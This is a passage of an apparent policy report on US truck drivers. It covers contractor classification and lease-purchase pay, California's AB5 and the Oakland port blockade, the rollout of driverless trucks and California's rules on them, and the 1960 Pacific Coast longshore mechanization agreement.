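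Court records contain the best figures on what these drivers earned. At TransAm, which its drivers sued, lease drivers averaged $0.227 a mile after expenses, while the industry average for large fleets, including benefits, was $0.709. One TransAm driver brought in $686,210 over more than two and a half years and took home $82,207, which is less than $33,000 a year. In a case against Schneider National, the drivers who sued had received business plans from a consulting firm based on revenue of $3,500 a week. The average Schneider truck brought in about that much, but the carrier paid leased drivers at most 65 percent of it, so the plans overstated a typical driver's revenue by roughly $63,000 a year.

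These figures come from carriers whose drivers sued them, so they may not be typical. Viscelli has also worked as an expert for drivers and sat on the task force, so his account and the task force's are not independent. But some task force members initially believed that lease-purchase could be a good route to owning a truck, and all of them eventually recommended a ban. They noted that no agency collects data on the programs, so nobody knows how a typical lease-purchase turns out.

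Drivers disagree about contractor status. Overdrive's *POLL*, a survey of the trade magazine's readers, describes the result as "meaningful" for at least half of those who had leased from a carrier. In an industry survey covered by Heavy Duty Trucking, about 55 percent of owner-operators working under a carrier's licence reported a net income of $75,000 or more. That group includes people who bought their trucks elsewhere, and the survey could not reach drivers who had already gone broke. Most likely, experienced owners often do well as contractors, while new recruits on a carrier's lease usually do not. Short-haul port drivers also did worse as contractors. *Setting the Record Straight on Independent Contracting* (Padin, 2023) cites a 2014 study that found median pay of $28,783 a year for contractors and $35,000 for employees.

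### One driver under three legal tests

A driver two years into a lease might have hauled for only one carrier, which prices every load. The driver pays for fuel and repairs and may occasionally turn down a load. Whether this driver is an employee depends on which law is at issue, because laws use different tests.

| Test | Where it applies | What decides it | The leased driver |
|---|---|---|---|
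| Common-law control | National Labor Relations Act, federal taxes | How far the company controls the way the work is done, weighed with other facts such as who supplies the equipment | Probably an employee, but open to dispute |
| Economic reality | Federal minimum wage and overtime | Whether the worker depends on the company for work or is really in business | Probably an employee |
| ABC | California wage law and unemployment insurance | The company must prove that (A) the worker is free from its control, (B) the work is outside its usual business, and (C) the worker has an established business of the same kind | An employee |

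The common-law test is the hardest to predict. The carrier dispatches the driver and sets the rates, which suggests employment. But the driver has signed a contract as a business, supplies the truck (though it is the carrier's truck) and can lose money, which suggests contractor status. Federal leasing rules add to the uncertainty because they require the carrier to have exclusive control of a leased truck but also state that this requirement is not meant to affect contractor status (Hanson Bridgett, 2026). The NLRB has also changed its approach. In 2019 it stressed a worker's chance to act as an entrepreneur, but in 2023 it went back to treating that as one factor among many, so a driver classified as a contractor under the 2019 approach could have been classified as an employee under the 2023 one.

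The U.S. Department of Labor says the economic reality test is broader. Under this test, paying for a truck does not make someone a business owner unless the payment comes with real decisions to make. In *DOL Independent Contractor Proposal*, the law firm Baker Donelson warns carriers that a relationship starts to look like employment when drivers can earn more only by working longer hours. Lease-operators fit that description. Viscelli found that the right to refuse loads was unlikely to raise their earnings much over time.

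Under Part B of the ABC test, a driver who hauls under a trucking company's licence is an employee, because the company cannot show that hauling freight is outside its usual business. This is true however the company treats the driver, and it applies even to a thirty-year veteran who has paid off the truck and chooses loads freely. Many independent truckers therefore saw the test as a threat, even if they despised lease-purchase.

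Many drivers whom companies call contractors are also employees under the older tests. *The Big Rig Overhaul* (Smith, Marvy and Zerolnick, 2014) collected rulings from California, Washington State, the federal Labor Department and the Internal Revenue Service that port drivers were employees. But each ruling covers one company or a handful of drivers, and other drivers remain contractors until someone brings another case. Swift, one of the largest truckload carriers, agreed in 2019 to pay $100 million to settle a suit covering about 20,000 drivers, or roughly $5,000 each before legal fees. The task force concluded that such suits had not reformed the programs.

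### What a contractor gives up

Employees can ask the NLRB to hold a union election if 30 percent of them sign in support, and a company whose workers vote for a union must bargain with it. In 2012 drivers at Toll Group, which employed them directly at the Port of Los Angeles, voted to join the Teamsters and soon had a contract. Contractors doing the same work for other companies had no right to such a vote. At a carrier that uses both kinds of driver, a union could represent only the employees, and the carrier could give more freight to the contractors.

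If contractors stop work together, the carrier may end their contracts, and a lease-operator who loses the contract usually loses the truck too. Even a short stoppage costs lease-operators more than it costs employees. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lease-operator receives $2,300 a week, spends $800 on fuel and upkeep, and owes $900 for the truck and insurance, which leaves $600. In a two-week strike, an employee would lose two weeks' wages, while the lease-operator would lose two weeks' take-home pay and still owe $1,800 for the truck and insurance, which is three weeks' normal take-home pay.

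Contractors who act together also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competing businesses to agree on prices, with prison terms of up to ten years. Congress exempted unions, but courts have generally limited the exemption to employees. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld an order expelling self-employed waste-grease haulers from a Teamsters local in Los Angeles that had fixed their prices. In 1990 it held that lawyers in Washington, D.C., who took court-appointed cases had broken the law by refusing new ones until their fees rose. Truckers who agree to turn down loads below a certain rate take a similar risk. They would be safe if a court later decided that they had been employees all along, but they would have to strike without knowing how it would rule.

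Contractors have some legal ways to act together. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could strike for better pay even if they were contractors, because they were selling their labor and not a product. That argument is harder to apply to truckers, whose rates also pay for equipment. A state can also authorize and supervise collective bargaining by contractors, as Massachusetts voters chose to do for ride-hail drivers in 2024. But for truckers, such a law would conflict with a 1994 federal law that bars states from regulating freight carriers' prices.

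Contracting also changes whom drivers see as allies. Viscelli found that contractors tended to identify with the carriers rather than with employee drivers, even those at the same firm. These drivers often did not think they shared an interest, whereas Olson's theory explains why people who do share one may still fail to act on it.

### Dynamex and AB5

California's ABC test came from a case about Dynamex, a delivery company that had turned its employee drivers into contractors in 2004. In April 2018 the state's Supreme Court adopted the test to decide whether such workers were covered by California's wage rules. Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), passed in 2019 and effective January 1, 2020, wrote the test into statute and extended it to other parts of state employment law. Legislators exempted many occupations, including doctors and lawyers, but not truckers, who had asked for an exemption. A separate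 exemption for dealings between two businesses might cover some owner-operators, but only if they met about a dozen conditions.

The California Trucking Association, which represents carriers, sued, arguing that the 1994 act preempted AB5. It said Part B would force carriers to replace contractors with employees, which would change their prices, routes and services. A federal judge agreed and blocked the law for trucking in January 2020. An appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one in April 2021, reasoning that AB5 was a general labor law about a company's dealings with its workers, not its customers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 30, 2022, which let the state enforce AB5 against trucking companies.

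AB5 governs matters such as pay, expenses and unemployment insurance, but the right to a union election depends on the federal common-law test. The NLRB could therefore classify a driver as a contractor even if the driver is an employee under California wage law.

About 70,000 owner-operators worked in California, by the trucking association's count. Under AB5 they could become employees, get their own operating licence and insurance, or leave the state. Carriers had an interest in opposing the law, and so did many drivers. Many had borrowed to buy trucks clean enough for the ports' emissions rules, and would still owe the loan if they took a job driving someone else's truck. Some had already been employees and preferred to choose their own hours. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main carriers' group, as speaking for more than 350,000 truckers nationally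 who chose contracting for its flexibility. The figure comes from an interested party and must include some who had little choice, but the preference is real. Kevin Rutherford, who teaches truckers to run their own businesses, told American Compass that some students dislike hearing that they would be better off as employees.

Owner-operators also disagree about whether drivers who lease on to a carrier are independent. One interviewed in Overdrive's *Are leased owner-operators truly independent contractors for fair-labor-law purposes?* said they are not, because they can only quit or do as the carrier demands.

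### The blockade of the Port of Oakland

On July 18, 2022, less than three weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, truckers began blocking the gates at the Port of Oakland, California's third-busiest container port. Several hundred took part, most of them owner-operators who wanted the state to suspend AB5 or exempt them from it. Within two days the largest terminal had closed. Longshore workers stayed outside, citing safety, and cargo stopped moving through most of the port. The port and the police then set aside areas for protest and kept the gates open, and by July 25 the terminals were working normally.

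Contractors can disrupt trade. The truckers had no union, strike fund or right to strike, yet a small share of the roughly 9,000 registered at the port stopped most of its operations for several days. They had a chokepoint, since containers can leave a terminal only through a few gates. Each trucker also had a reason to act, which Olson thought members of large groups lack. Many believed that AB5 would put them out of business, and they worked in one place where they could see who had joined in.

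The drivers won very little. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration replied that the law was three years old and offered help in complying with it. A union that stops a port can end its strike in exchange for a contract, but the Oakland truckers were protesting a statute and had nobody to sign a contract with. Protesting a statute probably also spared them antitrust trouble, since antitrust law generally exempts joint appeals to government. If they had blocked the gates to raise their rates, they would have had someone to bargain with but also a serious risk of prosecution or a lawsuit. Long-haul truckload drivers pick up at thousands of separate warehouses, so they have no similar gate to block.

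The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small truckers, joined the trucking association's suit against AB5 and added the argument that the law discriminated against interstate commerce. In March 2024, the judge who had originally blocked the law ruled for the state.

### The federal rule and the PRO Act

Federal wage rules have changed with each administration. Under the Biden administration's 2024 rule, investigators had to weigh all the facts of a working relationship. In May 2025 the Trump administration told them to stop using that rule, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Department of Labor proposes new rule*. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a replacement on November 19, 2026, effective January 22, 2027. The new rule gives the most weight to two "core" factors, control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit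 or loss. Under it, what happens in practice is more relevant than what a contract allows.

Trucking groups liked the new independent contractor rule for different reasons. Lockridge (2026) reports in *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* that requiring a driver to follow drug-testing and safety regulations or meet agreed delivery deadlines generally does not count as control under the rule. The ATA had asked for the rule to go further and let carriers impose safety measures that the law does not require, such as speed limiters and cameras, without turning contractors into employees, according to Land Line, OOIDA's magazine. OOIDA also supported contracting but objected to carriers that control drivers like employees while calling them contractors.

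The Labor Department's independent contractor rule has a limited effect on truckers. CCJ's *Labor Department moves to rescind Biden-era independent contractor rule* notes that truck drivers are exempt from federal overtime pay and that minimum-wage disputes in trucking are rare. The rule does not preempt state law, so AB5 still applies in California. The rule also does not affect who may vote in a union election.

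The Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act would let most leased drivers vote for a union by writing the ABC test into the National Labor Relations Act. It would also bar employers from permanently replacing strikers and lift the ban on secondary boycotts, so that a drivers' union could picket the warehouses a carrier serves. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but it never came to a vote in the Senate. On December 4, 2026, the ATA was again urging Congress to reject it (Guthrie 2026, *ATA to Congress*). A narrower bill, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, passed the House in June 2026 with votes from both parties (Gruenberg 2026, *Defying GOP leaders, House OKs pro-worker Faster Labor Contracts Act*). It would make employers start bargaining soon after workers vote for a union, which does not help drivers who cannot hold the vote.

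Supporters of the PRO Act tell owner-operators that it would change only their bargaining rights, not their taxes or their status under wage law. That is true of the bill's text, but a carrier that had to bargain with its contractors might stop using them, and independent truckers would then lose work even though their tax and wage-law status hadn't changed. Congress could avoid much of this by exempting contractors' joint bargaining from antitrust law without calling them employees. It could also ban lease-purchase agreements, as the task force recommended. H.R. 5423, a bill to carry out the task force's recommendations, would address the contracts that harm drivers most without affecting owners who bought their trucks from a dealer.

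## Driverless trucks and where they were allowed first, 2012 to 2026

Truckload drivers spend most of their working time on interstates between large warehouses, which makes their work easier to automate than any other kind of trucking. When startups began demonstrating self-driving trucks around 2016, reports and news stories warned that nearly all of the country's roughly 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers might lose their jobs.

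### Viscelli's forecast

The sociologist Steve Viscelli thought that number was far too high. In *Driverless?* (2018), he pointed out that many truckers drive on local streets, load and unload, or look after special freight, and that most of the engineers he interviewed expected reliable self-driving on local streets to take decades. He counted only long-distance jobs at large carriers that involve little besides highway driving, which came to about 294,000, or one in seven heavy-truck driving jobs.

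No dataset records how much uninterrupted highway driving a job involves, so Viscelli estimated the number of drivers who do it, starting with carriers' revenue. The 86 largest carriers of dry van freight, which travels in ordinary box trailers, took in $30.5 billion. Carriers that haul only dry van freight take in about $174,000 per driver, which implies roughly 175,000 drivers. The same method gives 36,000 drivers for refrigerated freight. Less-than-truckload carriers had about 127,000 drivers, and he assumed that 40 percent of them drive between terminals, which adds 51,000. He estimated up to 32,000 more from tractor counts at UPS and FedEx.

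The 83,000 less-than-truckload and parcel jobs in that total are among the best in trucking. Less-than-truckload drivers, many of them Teamsters, earned $69,208 on average, compared with $46,641 for dry van truckload drivers.

Viscelli compared six ways carriers might use the technology and judged one the most likely if government did nothing. In that scenario, a local driver takes a trailer from a warehouse to a yard beside an interstate exit. A driverless tractor then pulls it down the highway to a similar yard near its destination, where another local driver picks it up. He expected these hubs to create more than 100,000 local jobs, and online shopping to create many more in delivery. But without new policy, he expected those jobs to resemble port trucking, with low pay, unpaid waiting and drivers misclassified as contractors.

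The figure of 294,000 counts only drivers at the large carriers that could afford driverless trucks. Viscelli also expected small carriers to cut wages or run at a loss on the lanes where those trucks compete, which would leave their drivers worse off without adding to his total. His hub scenario also assumes that driverless trucks cannot manage the last few miles. He considered an alternative in which they drive directly between facilities, and wrote that it would do by far the most damage to jobs.

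### What Aurora and Kodiak have put on the road

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that makes a self-driving system for heavy trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in the spring of 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which had built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in that seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that the system did not need an observer. The observer did not drive, and Aurora continued to count the miles as driverless.

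In October 2025 Aurora extended its driverless network west with a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Trucking Dive reported that the route is hard to staff and hard for one driver to finish in a day. Aurora then had five driverless trucks, which had covered more than 100,000 miles. It expected to have ten by the end of the year and had just lost $201 million in a quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). In February 2026 Aurora announced ten routes, including a 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix (Aurora, 2026).

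Aurora has also moved away from hubs sooner than Viscelli expected. The February announcement promoted lanes that run directly to customers' sites. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists one for the hauler Detmar, between Aurora's facility in Midland, Texas, and a sand mine in Monahans. If direct lanes become normal, carriers will need fewer of the local drivers who were expected to replace long-haul drivers.

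The observers started to leave in the summer of 2026. In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora had promised a new fleet, built on a different manufacturer's truck, that could run without the observer PACCAR had wanted. In July Aurora (2026) reported that these trucks were on the road with no one behind the wheel. It planned to end the year with 200 driverless trucks, and Roush, which installs the equipment, expected to reach in October a rate of 1,000 trucks a year. Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) put Aurora's total at 440,000 miles as of June and reported that Hirschbach Motor Lines had agreed to buy 500 trucks. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that by October Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 level.

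Kodiak, its main rival, first ran driverless trucks for a customer on private roads in the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico, where they hauled sand to oil wells. By October 2026 its founder was talking about prioritizing highways.

Viscelli had published what he called the most aggressive timeline he could realistically envision. Pilot programs for driverless trucks might begin on a few stretches of highway within three years. A few large carriers would start using the trucks on Interstate 10 in the Southwest by 2025, and several thousand trucks would be running some time between 2025 and 2028. He got the region right, but the pilots began about four years late, and several thousand trucks by 2028 seems unlikely, though possible.

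The effect on jobs is still tiny. Aurora aims for more than 250,000 miles a year from each truck, according to the investor summary *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*, while a long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000. Two hundred trucks at that pace would do the work of 500 drivers, less than 0.2 percent of the jobs Viscelli thought were at risk.

Replacing all 294,000 drivers would take nearly 118,000 such trucks, or more than a century of production at 1,000 a year. Aurora designs its new equipment to last a million miles, or four years at this pace, so maintaining a fleet that size would require about 29,000 new sets of equipment a year. Manufacturers could build that many, since American buyers purchase far more new heavy trucks than that each year. But until production grows many times over, the trucks will affect drivers mainly through freight rates on particular lanes.

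### The trucks Congress left out

In 2012 California passed a law that allowed companies to test self-driving cars and told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the rules. The testing rules took effect in 2014 and excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh up to 80,000 pounds.

Bills in Congress used a similar cutoff. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed by voice vote in September 2017, would have let manufacturers put large numbers of self-driving vehicles on the road and barred states from setting their own performance standards for them. The Teamsters lobbied to keep trucks out, and both the House bill and its Senate counterpart covered only lighter vehicles. The union presented the exclusion of trucks as a victory for drivers.

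Leaving trucks out of the bill protected drivers less than it seemed to. The bill would have relaxed the rules for cars, so excluding trucks did not prohibit automating them, and the Senate never voted on its version. Existing federal law did not clearly ban driverless trucks either. In October 2018 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that its trucking regulations would no longer assume that a driver is human or is aboard the truck.

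The states therefore decided whether to allow driverless trucks. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let vehicles operate with no human inside and stopped its cities from adding their own rules. Arizona's governor invited testing by executive order in 2015 and extended the policy to vehicles without drivers in 2018. A company could run driverless trucks without winning over Congress or the Teamsters if two neighbouring states joined by an interstate allowed them.

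### California's human-operator bills

Unions in California asked for a law requiring a trained person aboard any self-driving vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more on public roads. The legislature passed the requirement as Assembly Bill 316 in 2023, with only a handful of votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that the DMV already had the authority to regulate heavy vehicles. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

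The DMV's ban remained in force throughout, so neither veto put a driverless truck on the road. The vetoes left the decision to lift the ban with an agency that answers to the governor, rather than with the legislature, where the unions had more support. The unions nominally had the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor since around 1980. Lobbying had worked about as well as Oliver and Marwell's argument about large groups would suggest, but it still failed because the governor alone could block the bills.

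The California DMV opened the state's roads to driverless trucks on April 28, 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry freight commercially. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 test miles at each stage, and light ones 50,000. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

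The law firm Covington says that only 200,000 of the 1,000,000 miles required for heavy trucks must be logged in California. The DMV can refuse a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. A company must get the DMV to modify its permit, and may have to log more miles, if it makes any of seven kinds of change to its system, including changing the days of the week on which it operates.

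If a driverless truck covers a million miles without a given kind of crash, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate for that kind of crash is below about one per 333,000 miles, or three over the distance driven. Aurora reports no collisions attributable to its system, which over 440,000 miles would support a claim of fewer than one per 147,000 miles. Human truckers are involved in somewhat more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so the million-mile requirement can expose a bad system but cannot show that a good one kills fewer people than human drivers do.

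The requirement doesn't delay developers much either. Ten trucks with safety drivers, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would finish the first stage in six months. Even with the DMV's review, a well-funded company could haul freight without drivers in California by 2028, and perhaps in 2027. That would put the state two or three years behind Texas.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued over the state's self-driving truck rules on August 5, 2026. The union accused the DMV of circumventing laws it must follow, and the headline of its announcement was about protecting the public from the dangers of driverless trucks (Teamsters California, 2026). The suit names several state agencies, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

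News coverage focused on jobs but gave different figures for how many were at risk. Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives its figure in the title, while Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) gives the union's estimate as around 400,000.

Neither figure is a usable forecast. California has roughly 200,000 employed heavy-truck drivers, so the lower figure amounts to all of them, including those who haul containers across Los Angeles or deliver concrete. The higher figure must include other occupations or self-employed drivers, and it is larger than Viscelli's estimate for the entire country. If California's drivers faced the same risk as the national average in his study, about 28,000 of their jobs would be exposed. This estimate is crude because California has a lot of short-haul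 port work, but it is probably closer to the truth than either of the union's figures.

The suit did not stop California from issuing permits. By August 18, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with approval to test heavy trucks in the state, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will inherit the case and the power to change the DMV's policy.

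In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses the union of abandoning its history of adapting to new technology. The machines the union adapted to in the past still needed drivers. The long-distance drivers it represents mostly work for less-than-truckload and parcel companies, which Viscelli expected to adopt driverless trucks after the truckload carriers did. He also thought those companies might hire outside driverless fleets to run between their terminals. The Teamsters lost freight to cheaper truckload carriers in the 1980s, so the union has good reason to resist driverless trucks before its own employers buy any.

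### Federal rules in 2025 and 2026

Some federal safety regulations are still written for trucks with drivers. A trucker who stops on the shoulder of a highway must set out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the agency that regulates truck safety, to accept flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. The agency refused at the end of 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency gave Aurora a three-month waiver.

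Even the rule on warning triangles could block driverless trucks without any action by a union or legislature. A company could comply only by getting someone to each stopped truck within ten minutes, which on a 1,000-mile desert route would mean stationing people all along the highway.

Developers want legislation as well as waivers. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced in July 2025, would let trucks with nobody aboard cross state lines under one federal framework and would preempt conflicting state laws. Supporters hoped to put such a framework into the next highway bill, since the existing law authorized spending only through September 30, 2026. Federal preemption would block laws requiring a human aboard in every state, as Newsom's two vetoes did in California.

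Covington reports that leading federal and state policymakers have promised to overturn or negate California's new rules. It also warns that federal vehicle law might preempt some of the equipment requirements, such as the indicator that shows when the automated system is engaged.

### The arithmetic of a 1,000-mile lane

Federal rules let truckers drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 consecutive hours off, with a half-hour break after 8 hours of driving. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a lone driver on the 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix must stop for 10 hours after 660 miles. The whole trip takes about 27 hours, including nearly 17 hours of driving. A driverless truck that makes one half-hour stop takes about 17 hours.

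Two drivers taking turns could already match that time, but the carrier has to pay both, and few people sleep well in a moving truck.

Carriers spent roughly 80 cents a mile on drivers' wages and 20 cents on benefits in 2024, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, so a driver costs about $1,000 on this lane. Aurora's subscription costs about 85 cents a mile. The truck also has fixed costs. If financing, insurance and permits come to $40,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, they add $400 to the trip for a truck that runs a human driver's 100,000 miles a year and $160 for one that runs 250,000.

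| Who is aboard | Trip time | Driver | Software | Truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver, no automation | 27 hours | $1,000 | $0 | $400 | $1,400 |
| Nobody | 17 hours | $0 | $850 | $160 | $1,010 |
| Required operator who must obey the 11-hour limit | 27 hours | $1,000 | $850 | $400 | $2,250 |
| Required operator who may sleep while the truck drives | 17 hours | $1,000 | $850 | $160 | $2,010 |

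The driverless truck saves the carrier $390 on the trip, about a sixth of the full cost. With a driver, the trip would cost roughly $2,300 including fuel, tires and repairs, which are about the same either way.

Little of that comes from the driver's pay. Removing the driver saves $1,000, but Aurora collects $850 of it. The carrier keeps the other $150 and gains another $240 because the truck keeps moving while a human would be asleep. In its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), Aurora also argues to customers that its system could more than double each truck's revenue on long lanes. The largest part of the driverless truck's advantage here comes from the 11-hour driving limit, a safety rule meant to keep tired people off the road.

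The advantage shrinks on shorter trips. According to Viscelli, the average dry van load travels about 500 miles, which one driver can cover in a single shift. The carrier would save $75 on the driver and would gain from the truck only if it found another load to haul overnight. If the carrier pays local drivers $100 at each end to move the trailer to and from a highway hub, even the 1,000-mile saving falls from $390 to $190. That helps explain why Aurora started with long desert lanes and then pushed for direct delivery to customers.

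### What a human-operator rule does to the saving

A bill like the ones Newsom vetoed would turn the $390 saving into a loss of $610 if the operator may sleep while the truck drives, or $850 if the operator has to obey the 11-hour limit. Under that limit, the truck covers no more ground than before, and the carrier pays for both a driver and a machine that does the driver's work. The carrier might still pay something for fewer crashes, but the software would save it no labor. If the operator may sleep, the software is worth at most 24 cents a mile, less than a third of Aurora's price.

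The rule would therefore work almost like a ban on long-haul automation, even though it allows the technology on the road. This is why both sides fought so hard over it. Aurora accepted a similar arrangement for a year because PACCAR wanted an observer in the seat, but it had investors' money to cover the loss. A trucking company buying 500 trucks would not have that money.

An operator rule also protects the job better than the wage. If regulators let the operator sleep and Aurora keeps its price, the carrier would save money by paying the operator less than $390 for the 17-hour trip, or about $23 an hour including benefits. A solo driver on the same lane costs the carrier about $60 per hour of driving. Truckload drivers have no union contract to set the operator's pay, so carriers would have a strong incentive to offer the lower rate to someone they need only for legal reasons.

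Viscelli instead preferred having one experienced driver lead a convoy of driverless trucks. In a two-truck convoy, with each truck pulling its own load, the carrier would pay $1,000 for the driver and $850 for the second truck's software, or $925 per load, and both trucks would still stop when the driver had to rest. The saving is small at Aurora's price, though software that only has to follow another truck should be cheaper to build than software that drives alone. A rule requiring one person per truck would prohibit these convoys, but a rule requiring one person per convoy could permit them. Viscelli thought the lead drivers would be better trained and better paid than most long-haul drivers are now. The big developers showed little interest, probably because they were trying to remove the driver altogether.

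### Did weak labor put the trucks in the Sun Belt?

Several facts suggest that workers' inability to object was not Aurora's main reason for choosing Texas and Arizona, although union density in both states is among the lowest in the country.

Few truckload drivers in any state have a union contract they could invoke against driverless trucks, so the drivers' weakness cannot explain why a company chose Texas over Ohio. North and South Carolina have even lower union density than Texas, and neither got the trucks first. Pennsylvania, Aurora's home state, passed a law in 2022 that allows driverless vehicles, including heavy trucks, yet the company started in Texas, 1,200 miles from its headquarters.

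Weather explains much of why driverless trucks came to the Southwest first. Aurora did not announce that its trucks could run driverless in bad weather until February 2026, and snow is harder for them than rain. For the same reason, Viscelli's timeline, written before any of the companies had a driverless route, put snowy regions several years after the Southwest. Freight is also part of the explanation. Dallas, Houston and Phoenix have large warehouse districts, and the highways between them are long and straight, with some routes over 660 miles, where driverless trucks have the greatest advantage.

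But the 1,000-mile lane ends in Phoenix because California's DMV did not allow the trucks in, not because of weather or freight. The California border is about 150 miles further west on the same interstate, and the desert on the California side is no harder to drive through than the desert in Arizona. Los Angeles, which is beyond the border, has the country's busiest container ports.

Unions had some part in California's delay, though less than the Teamsters might claim. The DMV excluded heavy vehicles in 2014, before the unions' campaign and before any company was ready to run driverless freight. The unions' own bills never became law. But they made the issue politically difficult for Newsom, who had to veto popular bills two years in a row, and that may have made his administration slower to lift the ban. Even if the unions caused all of the delay between Texas and California, they would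 have gained two or three years.

Driverless trucks seem to have started in this region because of its weather and freight, and state law then determined which parts of it they could enter. Workers' weakness instead determined who had a say once the trucks arrived. The triangle rule, PACCAR's request and California's ban each delayed driverless trucks for a while, but drivers on the affected lanes had no vote in any of them, because a truckload carrier can buy driverless trucks without negotiating with its workers.

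The carriers that signed up first are consistent with unions slowing adoption. Viscelli's analysis lists union presence among the factors that affect adoption, and it rates truckload as the strongest case for automation, although less-than-truckload and parcel routes between terminals are more regular and should be easier to automate. Aurora's list of partners includes Hirschbach, Schneider and Werner, which are truckload companies with nonunion drivers, and FedEx, whose drivers are mostly nonunion. The list does not include UPS, the largest Teamster employer.

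That is suggestive at best. UPS invested in TuSimple, another self-driving truck company, in 2019 and moved freight in Arizona on its trucks with people aboard, so a Teamster contract did not keep UPS from trying the technology. It is harder to say whether the contract would keep UPS from running the trucks with no one aboard, because nobody has yet offered a driverless service large enough to handle a national parcel network's freight.

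## Dockworkers, train crews and pilots, from the container to 2026

In the 1950s, shipping companies on the Pacific Coast had less freedom to bring in machines than truckload carriers have today, because the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) could close every port from San Diego to Bellingham, Washington, and its contracts set the size of work crews and the weight of each load. In 1960 the union gave up most of those limits in exchange for payments from employers.

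### The 1960 bargain on the Pacific Coast

Many of the limits existed to create extra work. Cargo that arrived on pallets had to touch the dock, and longshoremen often unloaded and restacked it before it went any further. Eight men worked in the hold at each hatch, and slings could carry no more than 2,100 pounds. The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement ended the extra handling, cut the minimum crew in the hold to four, and kept the load limit only for jobs that crews still did as they had in 1937 (Keesling, 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). Employers could bring in new machinery as long as it was safe and did not speed up the work unduly.

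In return, employers paid $27.5 million over five and a half years into a fund for fully registered longshoremen, the men with first claim on the work. A renewal in 1966 added $34.5 million over five years and offered $13,000 to men who retired at 62 with 25 years' service. Men who stayed on after qualifying lost $83.33 for each month they delayed, up to $3,000.

The ILWU's leaders had watched trucks and railroads take coastal cargo away from ships, and by 1957 they had concluded that change was coming anyway. Harry Bridges, the union's president, tried to bargain jointly with the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union on the East and Gulf Coasts, which would have left shippers no other American coast to turn to. Those talks failed in 1959, and Bridges then began to negotiate over machinery.

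| Pacific Coast docks | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longshore hours (millions) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Cargo (millions of tons) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 56.5 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 4.70 |
| Labor cost per ton, not adjusted for inflation | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.31 |

Hours rose for the first six years because trade grew faster than productivity. The union even complained that employers were buying too few machines, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to supply more forklifts and winches, according to Air Freight News. Then containers became common, and containerized cargo at West Coast ports grew from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* says a ship took 11,088 hours of longshore work before containers and about 850 after. Between 1966 and 1977 hours fell by 55 percent, though tonnage rose by 81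 percent.

The union probably accepted too little money for the agreement. At 1960 productivity, handling the cargo of 1961 to 1965 would have taken about 19 million more hours, worth roughly $97 million at each year's hourly labor cost, while employers paid $27.5 million. This estimate credits the agreement with every productivity improvement, including some that would have come without it. The registered men still did well, with higher pay and money to retire on, and most of the loss fell on people the ports never hired.

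By 1971 the members wanted more than a fund. Their 134-day strike, interrupted by a Taft-Hartley injunction, won fully registered men a guarantee of 36 hours' work a week. A tax of $1 a ton on containers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port helped pay for it.

### New York's guaranteed pay

In 1958, New York members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) refused to handle containers that non-members had packed away from the pier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972). Two years later, an arbitration board set a charge on those containers of $1 a ton on ships fitted largely for containers and 35 cents a ton on conventional ships. USMX's current contract reprints the award.

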